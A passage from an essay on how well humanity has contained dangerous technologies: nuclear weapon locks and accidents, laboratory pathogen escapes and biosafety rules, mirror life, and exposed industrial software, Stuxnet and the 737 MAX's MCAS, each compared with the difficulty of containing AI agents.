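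The Joint Chiefs had a serious point, since weapons would be useless to a unit that couldn't unlock them during a Soviet attack. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, answered it in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He wrote that the locks were too simple to make the weapons less reliable. Sending troops the code required communications, but any real system of control already needed a way to send them the order to fire. In an emergency, commanders could also restore the earlier level of readiness by giving the codes to the American officers guarding the weapons.

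On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use them. Wiesner had said the locks would probably stop a deranged individual and deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis, but couldn't guarantee that a weapon would be useless to an organised group that seized it. General Maxwell Taylor, who had visited the laboratories, reported that the simpler lock would hold up a skilled intruder for two to four hours. He added in his memo (National Security Archive, 1962) that the scientists were setting their own objectives because nobody had told them what the locks were supposed to achieve.

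Kennedy's government largely stopped sending warheads for allied forces in January 1961 while officials studied the problem, but it decided to resume before it had installed any locks. The National Security Archive's *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records a plan to go from about 500 warheads to roughly 1,580 by July. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, conceded that the United States had done things in the wrong order by selling the allies aircraft and missiles first, but said that it had to honour the commitment. Senator Henry Jackson told him that this was proliferation. Everyone in the room accepted that the danger was real, but the government went ahead because earlier sales had made refusing look like bad faith.

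Locks on nuclear weapons, known as permissive action links (PALs), spread slowly. During a conflict between two NATO members in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many American tactical weapons still had no locks. The armed services eventually accepted PALs, partly because they could then disperse their weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. Later versions disable the weapon if somebody enters too many wrong codes. The locks worked as intended, but they also made commanders more willing to move weapons around.

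### Eight zeros and a bicycle lock

Kennedy's order didn't cover the Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locking them until a feasibility report was ready. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, later claimed that the crews' unlock code was 00000000 until 1977.

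Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force, when asked by Congress, said nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) responded by citing the 1973 edition of the Air Force's own manual, which required crews to leave the code switches at eight zeros under normal conditions. That alone proves little, because a crew could have entered another code in wartime, but the launch checklist had no step for doing so. Crews were simply to turn the switch that unlocked the missiles.

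Blair also quotes the official 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It describes a plan to remove the unlock code from the launch centres and send it to crews only with a launch order, which is strong evidence that the crews had the code before then. Schlosser's sources told him that every Minuteman site shared one code, according to candlerblog's *The Truths Behind ‘Dr. Strangelove’* (2014). This fits Blair's account but doesn't prove that the code was all zeros. The Air Force may have meant that zeros on a panel didn't count as a code. If so, its denial was true but didn't answer Congress's question of whether the lock would have stopped anybody.

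A single officer still couldn't have fired the missiles by entering eight zeros, because launching took two people with keys. Today it takes launch votes from two separate crews, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. The 1977 change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. This meant letting one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty, so it needed a better lock to compensate. Blair says crews had long been sleeping on duty anyway and the Air Force had knowingly ignored it, which is a clear case of the normalisation of deviance.

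Britain relied on simpler equipment for longer. Until the late 1990s, the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs by turning a bicycle-lock key, and the bombs had no other security. Jones, in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, reports that the military had resisted civil servants' proposals to fit PALs. According to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007), British submarine commanders could also, in theory, launch without a code from the prime minister, though the defence ministry defended its safeguards. There is a case for this arrangement in a small country, where one attack on London could kill everyone who held a code. It depends on the officers being trustworthy, and none is known to have abused that trust.

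### Accidents and lapses

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* lists 32 accidents, about one a year. None caused even a partial nuclear explosion. In several, the conventional explosives inside a bomb went off, but only the crashes at Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968) spread nuclear material widely, according to a compilation by Reese for a military medical institute.

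In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In one of them, all but one of the safety mechanisms failed to stop the arming sequence. A government engineer later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe.

The official list covers only the more serious cases. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* reports that a 1970s study found at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons had been involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Most of these were presumably minor. Blair cites nearly 1,500 reportable Air Force incidents from 2009 to 2013, ranging from faulty handling equipment to deliberate breaches of safety rules.

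Some later failures were lapses in custody. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without noticing they carried real nuclear warheads, and the bomber flew them to Louisiana. The warheads were very unlikely to explode, but for about 36 hours nobody knew they were missing, and they had none of the protection nuclear weapons are supposed to have. Soon afterwards, a missile crew fell asleep while they were supposed to be watching a container of launch codes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force said the codes were obsolete and had stayed locked up.

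On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They reached the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium, which can be used to make nuclear bombs, and painted slogans on the outside. The Energy Department's inspector general found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response. An important camera had been broken for about six months, and guards who heard the activists hammering on the wall mistook them for maintenance workers. The activists never got inside, and better-equipped intruders might not have either, but they should not have been able to reach the building.

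### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

The record on the spread of nuclear weapons is much better. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Sweden, South Korea and several other countries explored building a bomb and stopped. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945.

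Kennedy was forecasting what would happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, and his forecast may have helped those efforts succeed. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sent inspectors to nuclear plants, and offered allies protection so that they wouldn't need their own bombs. This is the best historical support for Pinker's view, because many governments recognised a danger and refused a weapon they could probably have built. The spread was also easier to control because making enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb takes large, expensive plants, which foreign intelligence services have a fair chance of finding.

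### Good control or good luck?

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan used the American record to compare two theories of dangerous technology. High reliability theory came largely from Berkeley researchers who had studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They thought an organisation could run a hazardous system very safely if its leaders put safety first, provided backups, trained people to act well on their own and learned from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accidents theory. He argued that some systems are so complex that faults combine in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before anyone can step in. He concluded that such systems will have serious accidents sooner or later, however hard people try to prevent them.

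The theories differ most clearly on backups. If one alarm misses an attack one time in 100, adding an equally reliable, independent alarm cuts the chance of missing it to one in 10,000. Perrow would reply that alarms are rarely independent, and that a second one complicates the system and can itself go wrong.

Sagan chose nuclear weapons because they seemed to favour the optimists. The military had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. If he still found dangerous near misses, and an organisation that learned poorly from them, that would be strong evidence for Perrow's view.

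During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

The crash near Thule showed how a backup can create a new danger. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its early-warning radar there so that, if commanders suddenly lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, much as they would in a Soviet attack.

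Military officials also resisted warnings about safety. In the early 1970s, two Sandia scientists briefed officials on the risk that fire could arm a weapon, and brought circuit boards that had burned in real incidents. Burr reports that the officials thought the weapons were safe enough, and that people were indignant at the laboratories for blowing the whistle on themselves. The briefing took some years to affect how the military deployed its weapons.

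Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, objected that Sagan had made a straw man of their work, in which they described how some organisations avoid failure without claiming that others would. The accident that Perrow's theory predicts has never happened, which also counts somewhat against the theory, although Perrow never said how long it would take.

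We can't tell from the record alone how large the risks have been. If each of the Pentagon's 32 accidents had independently carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been a 19 per cent chance of getting through all of them without one. At 10 per cent, the chance would have been only 3 per cent, so the average risk was probably lower than that. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 44 per cent chance of going 81 years without one. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would be less than 2 per cent. The absence of nuclear war over that time is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk, but it hardly counts against a lower one that would still be intolerable over a few centuries.

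Good control helped prevent nuclear explosions in accidents. Engineers designed later bombs so that an accidental blast in their conventional explosives would almost certainly not set off a nuclear one, and in many early accidents the nuclear core was stored separately. The last switch at Goldsboro was also a deliberate safeguard. Luck seems to have mattered more in the false alarms. At Volk Field, for example, no safeguard ensured that an officer would reach the runway in time to stop the planes.

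### How the nuclear case compares with AI

Only governments have held nuclear weapons, and at first the United States didn't trust its own military with them. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs, and the armed services took them over in stages that ended in 1967, according to a Pentagon history posted by the Nautilus Institute (2015). Even after that, everyone who handled the weapons was under orders and subject to arrest. By contrast, private companies build the leading AI models, and anyone can download a model with open weights.

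Governments loosened control over nuclear weapons mainly to gain speed, military strength and the goodwill of allies. In the 1980s, safety experts wanted a less sensitive explosive in the warhead of the Trident submarine missile, but the Navy overruled them because the extra weight would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. Gebara (2026) told Congress in April that China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, which leaves less time to discover that the warning is false. Developers and users have a stronger and more constant reason to give AI agents access, because they benefit whenever an agent does some work, while nobody profits daily from a poorly secured bomb.

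A government can also withdraw nuclear weapons it has deployed abroad. The United States had more than 7,000 in Europe in the early 1970s and now has roughly a hundred. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

The public usually learned about nuclear failures late. Maggelet and Oskins (2014) point out in *How Many Broken Arrows?* that the Pentagon's official list of accidents grew from 17 in 1968 to 32 in 1980 and still left out four accidents with Thor missiles in 1962. IDGA's *Air Force Strips 17 Officers of Missile Launch Duty After Test Failings* reports that in 2013 the Air Force called an inspection at Minot a success, then quietly removed 17 officers from launch duty. The public did not learn until 2016 that airmen had damaged a nuclear-armed missile in its Colorado silo in 2014, according to the South China Morning Post.

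Thefts can stay hidden even from the people guarding the material. By the end of 2023, governments had reported more than 4,000 incidents to the International Atomic Energy Agency's database of lost, stolen and trafficked nuclear and radioactive material, which dates back to 1993. About 350 had a known or likely link to trafficking or malicious use, and few of those involved material that could go into a bomb. But governments can report only what they discover. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a worker at a Russian nuclear institute, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months, in amounts small enough to pass as normal losses. The total was a small fraction of what a simple bomb needs. The institute hadn't noticed that any uranium was gone, and the police caught him by chance when they arrested acquaintances of his for stealing batteries.

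## How well has dangerous biological work been contained?

Unlike stolen uranium, an escaped virus can multiply, so a laboratory that loses a tiny amount may start an epidemic. Biologists manage this danger with four biosafety levels, each requiring stricter barriers, equipment and training than the one below. Level 1 is for organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for deadly ones such as Ebola, many of which have no vaccine or treatment. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this scale.

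Laboratory staff have a stronger personal reason to be careful than almost any AI developer, because they are usually the first to be infected when a pathogen escapes. They have still let some very dangerous pathogens escape, mostly by mistake rather than because anyone chose to take the risk.

### Smallpox, SARS and anthrax

In the summer of 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. She died on 11 September and is the last person known to have died of the disease. The last natural case had been in Somalia the year before, but Parker worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) had been trying to reduce the number of such laboratories, and this one was due to close by the end of the year. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct. The safety regulator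 prosecuted the university, which was acquitted after expert witnesses disputed that route. Hardly anyone doubts that the virus came from the laboratory, but nobody knows for certain how it reached her.

Governments later agreed to keep smallpox at only two sites, one in the United States and one in Russia. In July 2014, people moving a laboratory on a government research campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials of it in cold storage. The vials dated from the 1950s, and two still contained live virus, so the belief that only two sites held smallpox had been wrong for about 30 years. Nobody caught the disease. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) blame weak inventories and a failure to pass on knowledge within the institution.

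SARS killed nearly 800 people before health authorities stopped it in July 2003. The virus then escaped from laboratories three times in nine months. In Singapore in August, one person fell ill and 84 were exposed. In Taiwan in December, one person fell ill and 74 were exposed. In Beijing the following April, there were 11 cases and 747 people were exposed. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* gives only four cases for Beijing, probably because it leaves out people who caught the virus outside the laboratory. One of those people, the mother of an infected researcher, died. Blacksell and colleagues attribute all three escapes to procedural errors.

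In May 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had shipped live anthrax to dozens of laboratories in the United States and abroad over about ten years. Dugway's staff believed they had killed the bacteria, and the site learned otherwise only when a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in its sample. Nobody fell ill. Less than a year earlier, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps regulate American laboratories that handle anthrax, had potentially exposed its own staff to it in much the same way.

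The source of the 1977 influenza is disputed. That year an H1N1 strain appeared in China and the Soviet Union after an absence of about 20 years. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and since influenza mutates constantly, somebody had probably kept it frozen. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* lists the outbreak as a laboratory escape. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) includes it among seven well-studied cases. Other researchers think it came from a trial of a live vaccine. People would still be responsible for the outbreak, but it would be little evidence of how well laboratories contain viruses. The origin of COVID-19 is even more contested, and neither case is a sound basis for estimating how often laboratories fail.

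### What the counts miss

Blacksell and colleagues searched a medical index and three specialist databases for reports of laboratory failures published in English, Chinese or German between January 2000 and September 2021. Of the 164 reports they found, 94 met their criteria. These described 309 infections acquired in laboratories, eight of them fatal. They also found 16 escapes, including 12 in which the pathogen got past the laboratory's outer barrier.

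Parts of this record are reassuring. Half the infections were with one common type of salmonella, and 109 of those came from a single American outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. Only three infections involved pathogens from the most dangerous group. Blacksell and colleagues think this may be because the rules for such pathogens are stricter and few people work with them. Infections also seem to have become rarer since 1951, when a survey of about 5,000 laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths.

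But the totals of 309 infections and eight deaths leave out much of the harm that laboratories and vaccine factories have done to other people. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people became infected with brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can last for months. The totals include neither these people nor the mother who died in Beijing. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues cite 70 reported leaks that led to outbreaks among the wider public, over a longer period.

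Laboratories also fail to report many of their accidents. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require them to do so. Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in Canada in nearly 22 years, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine in six years. The gap is even wider in Europe, where Blacksell and colleagues found 28 infections in all. A survey cited in *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* found 94 in Belgium alone between 2007 and 2012.

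*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier one, counts 712 human cases from 2000 to 2024. That is more than twice the earlier count. The three extra years can hardly explain the whole increase, so the total probably depends a good deal on how researchers search.

Some escapes are discovered only through genetics. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* traces a salmonella strain that commercial suppliers sell to laboratories around the world. Its close relatives have been found in rivers, fruit and vegetables, and they continue to infect people and animals. The strain must have escaped several times, apparently without anyone noticing.

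### How small risks add up

The risk of an accident looks different across many laboratories than it does within one, where staff may work for decades without an accident and reasonably conclude that the laboratory is safe. In 2014 the American public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated from government records that a level 3 laboratory had about a 0.2 per cent chance per year of a staff infection. For a laboratory experimenting with a virulent influenza virus that spreads easily, they put the chance of starting a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per year.

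If each laboratory has an independent yearly risk p, the chance of at least one accident among n laboratories in t years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ.

The table applies this over 20 years, using 0.2 per cent for an infection and the lower figure, 0.01 per cent, for a pandemic.

| Laboratories | At least one infection | At least one pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 33% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 18% |
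| 100, if both risks are a hundredth as high | 4% | 0.2% |

Very few laboratories did experiments of this kind in 2014, so the row for 100 shows what could happen if the work became common. The chance of at least one accident depends heavily on how many people take the risk, as with the 50 developers who each might grant an AI dangerous access.

The last row matters because critics thought the published rate was far too high. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had run one of the most disputed influenza experiments, objected that an average across American laboratories was a poor guide to his own. His staff had vaccines, antiviral drugs and extra protective equipment, and he estimated that the risk was many times lower. Precautions do differ between laboratories, but Dugway's staff were also confident in theirs, so a laboratory's own account of its safety needs an independent check.

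A rougher calculation gives a similar rate of infection. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the United States had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008, and laboratories reported 11 infections between 2004 and 2010. That is about 0.12 per cent per laboratory per year. The true rate is probably higher, because the 11 reports cover only "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most closely, and many of the 1,362 laboratories didn't handle those.

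None of the 11 infections killed anyone or spread to anyone else. Ten were brucellosis or tularaemia and the other was a fungal disease, and people almost never catch any of these from one another. The record is therefore very weak evidence about how often influenza infections would lead to outbreaks.

### The Asilomar rules

Biologists have sometimes restricted their own work before anything went wrong. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and barred a few altogether. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these rules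 into formal guidelines in 1976.

The guidelines were strict at first, and NIH relaxed them over the following years as evidence came in. This differed from the normalisation of deviance because researchers had deliberately tested some of the feared hazards, and NIH changed the rules through a committee that anyone could watch. Asilomar is therefore a good model for relaxing a rule, and it also shows that experts can overestimate a danger.

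The scientists at Asilomar had several advantages. The techniques were new, few laboratories used them, and most American ones depended on NIH funding. The biotechnology industry hardly existed, so nobody had customers waiting. The pause lasted only about seven months.

NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. They apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so an accident with an unmodified germ can fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that covers all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". According to NIH's comparison (2026), the new policy would cover unmodified germs that make people ill and would require institutions to report any incident in a level 3 or level 4 laboratory. The public had until 19 October to comment on the draft.

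### Cloned and edited babies

In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) argues that people should not build AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything. He lists technologies humanity has already chosen not to pursue, including human cloning, inherited changes to human genes and advanced biological weapons.

Cloning is his best example. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. This restraint is impressive because there is no binding worldwide treaty against cloning people, and not even a federal ban in the United States. But few people want a clone, and attempts in animals often end in miscarriages and deformities, so doctors have given up little by holding back.

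Biological weapons are a much weaker example of containment. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years.

The refusal to make inherited changes to human genes lasted until November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although safe ways to keep parents from passing on the virus already existed. Scientists around the world condemned him almost unanimously. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him three million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. By then a third edited child had been born. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

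Nearly everyone in the field had agreed not to create gene-edited babies, but He Jiankui did it with ordinary equipment and a few helpers. Some foreign scientists knew of his plans and failed to stop him. No wave of imitators followed in the next few years, and his punishment probably helped prevent one. Society could respond after the fact because the risk fell mainly on three children. With a pathogen that spreads, a prison sentence for the person responsible may come much too late to limit the harm.

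### Mirror-image bacteria

One striking recent refusal concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses mostly one. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that natural amino acids are almost all left-handed and natural sugars right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune defences might not stop it, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not either.

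On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to any attempt to create mirror life and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that some of them had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it. This case fits the "nobody would be dumb enough" argument unusually well, because people who wanted to build it saw the danger and stopped before they could.

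ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has since recommended a worldwide moratorium on work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and that two charitable funders have refused to pay for it. The American government also barred federal funding for it in July 2026. There is still no binding international ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary pledges from scientists and funders, which could lead to government action later.

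The refusal to build mirror life hasn't faced a real test yet. In November 2026, Glickstein and four colleagues wrote in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* adds that this would take a great deal of money. But the UN's scientific advisory board, quoted in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), concluded in March that the ability to build it is growing, and that further progress could make it cheaper and increase the range of people who might try.

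Scientists disagree about where to stop. Mirror versions of single molecules last longer in the body and could make good drugs. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could help manufacture them, but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that it would be a mistake to put the limit "just before the final bad outcome". He would leave a margin, so that somebody who slightly exceeds the limit doesn't put the world at risk.

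The biochemist David Perrin doubts that the danger is so great. He points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and thinks several common antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. He expects ordinary drug-resistant germs to be the bigger threat. He may be right, but refusing to build mirror bacteria would still sacrifice very little, because most of the benefits come from mirror molecules. In Oehm's words, "Mirror bacteria are not very useful, but very dangerous." AI agents are both useful and potentially dangerous, so it is much harder to get everyone to refuse to build them.

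### American rules on risky pathogens

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, often to learn how it might evolve or to prepare a vaccine. In October 2014, after the lapses with anthrax and smallpox, the American government paused funding for some of this work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017.

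The latest rules are stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or creating mirror organisms, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review experiments that only might have such an outcome. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

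The policy has large gaps. It covers research at institutions that take federal money for biology, and only encourages others to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop all such research in the United States. The policy also exempts most purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents.

Scientists must first judge whether their own experiment is dangerous, and they may lose the grant if they say yes. The government tries to deter false statements with penalties, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists said no.

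The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines several kinds of banned research so broadly that it will hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording could make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's news summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November to issue detailed guidance.

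### How biology compares with AI

Far more organisations hold dangerous pathogens than nuclear weapons. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 38 level 4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011, several thousand at level 3, and 10,639 Americans approved to handle select agents. Universities, companies and armies all run such laboratories. Each laboratory needs a building, trained staff and a supply of the pathogen, and governments can inspect it, whereas someone who downloads an open-weights AI model needs only a suitable computer.

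Laboratories rarely gain anything from letting a pathogen out, and when they neglect containment, it is usually to save time or money. In 2007, foot and mouth disease virus leaked from old, damaged drains at the Pirbright research site in England and infected nearby farms. People at the site had worried about the pipes for years, but nobody had provided the money to replace them. Containment is a running cost for biologists, who can still learn from a virus that never leaves the building. But it can take away most of what an AI developer is trying to sell, because an agent that books flights has to act outside its sandbox.

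Nobody can recall a pathogen that is spreading freely, or an AI model whose weights have been published. Descendants of the 1977 influenza circulated for more than 30 years. But health officials stopped all three SARS escapes by tracing contacts and isolating the sick, and anthrax rarely spreads between people. Whether anyone can contain an escape depends on the pathogen and on how soon somebody notices.

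People outside the laboratory often noticed these failures first, or somebody found them by chance. Doctors identified Parker's illness before anyone at the laboratory knew of a leak, a customer discovered Dugway's live anthrax, and somebody found the smallpox vials while moving the contents of a cold room. Governments have also hidden failures. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

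## What happened when software was given control of plants, aircraft and markets?

Software that runs a waterworks, steadies an aircraft or trades shares has to act on the world to be useful, as an AI agent does. People have given such software authority for decades, so its record is probably the closest precedent for AI agents. That record also bears on LeCun's version of the argument, since he compares AI to cars with brakes and jets that engineers have tested.

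### Pumps and valves on the internet

A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that opens valves and starts pumps. It exchanges commands with other machines using rules called protocols, many of which engineers designed for closed networks inside a single plant. Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* notes that Modbus, a very common protocol, has no encryption and doesn't require authentication. That was reasonable when only people inside the plant could send commands. Operators then gave staff and suppliers remote access to the equipment, but often kept the old protocols.

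Several companies scan the internet for industrial equipment that answers strangers. Their totals differ enormously because they look for different things:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, early 2026 | Computers worldwide running industrial control services or tools | About 134,000 |
| Umbelino, 2025 | Internet addresses per month answering in any of 15 industrial protocols | About 180,000 |
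| Comparitech, 2026 | Suspected industrial controllers answering on the usual Modbus port | 179 |

The first figure comes from Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), which found about 4 per cent more than in 2024. The second comes from Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, who warns that some of the addresses belong to decoys that researchers set up to attract hackers. He found about 2,600 exposures in the United Kingdom, while Flare's *427 or 4 Devices?* found 564 after removing 466 that weren't what they seemed. Many exposed devices also control nothing more dangerous than heating or lighting. In an earlier Censys count of over 40,000 American devices, which Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report* reproduces, more than half used building-control protocols. The number of dangerous connections is therefore well below the headline totals, though nobody knows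 by how much.

*After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota and briefly shut down the well and treatment plant in the town of Braham. Censys describes a warning from CISA, the American cyber security agency, that intruders had been changing passwords on exposed controllers to lock operators out. Some communities had to boil their water, and operators ran equipment by hand for long periods.

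Many pump houses, substations and well sites have no permanent staff, and a mobile connection may be the only practical way to reach them. Connecting those sites is justified, since otherwise somebody would have to drive out to adjust a pump. But an operator can keep strangers out by putting the controller behind a firewall or a private network that admits only approved users. The clearest oversights are mobile modems that an operator, supplier or contractor installed without recording them. CISA warned that routine security scans may miss these modems. The people responsible for security never decided to accept the risk of these connections, because they didn't know about them.

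### Stuxnet

Disconnecting a plant from the internet doesn't fully protect it either. In June 2010 a small security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that had reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, but Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks. It had first infected several Iranian companies, some of which worked with industrial equipment, so somebody probably unknowingly carried it into the plant.

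Engineers at such a plant use ordinary computers to program the controllers. Umbelino explains that Stuxnet hijacked a file on those computers and inserted instructions into programming sessions that the controllers already accepted. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators saw normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it.

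Isolation still made the attack much harder. The attackers needed several unpublished software flaws and detailed knowledge of the plant, whereas those who attacked American waterworks could start from controllers that anyone could find. But the people who ran Natanz had the same problem as Alice's employers. They couldn't seal the plant completely and keep it working, because its engineers had to bring in files and reprogram the machines.

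### How the 737 MAX's software gained authority

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can make an aircraft stall, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

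At first MCAS could act only at high speeds and in conditions rare in commercial flight, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing therefore let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The limit applied only to each activation, so if the pilots corrected MCAS and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

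Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights. Boeing had already built a more cautious version for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the MAX version was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures", which it was.

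Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much backup the system needs. Boeing kept the single sensor because it had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond promptly.

After MCAS became more powerful, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept the same rating, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air accidents. But the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser. A faulty sensor also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing didn't simulate all of these effects together in either assessment.

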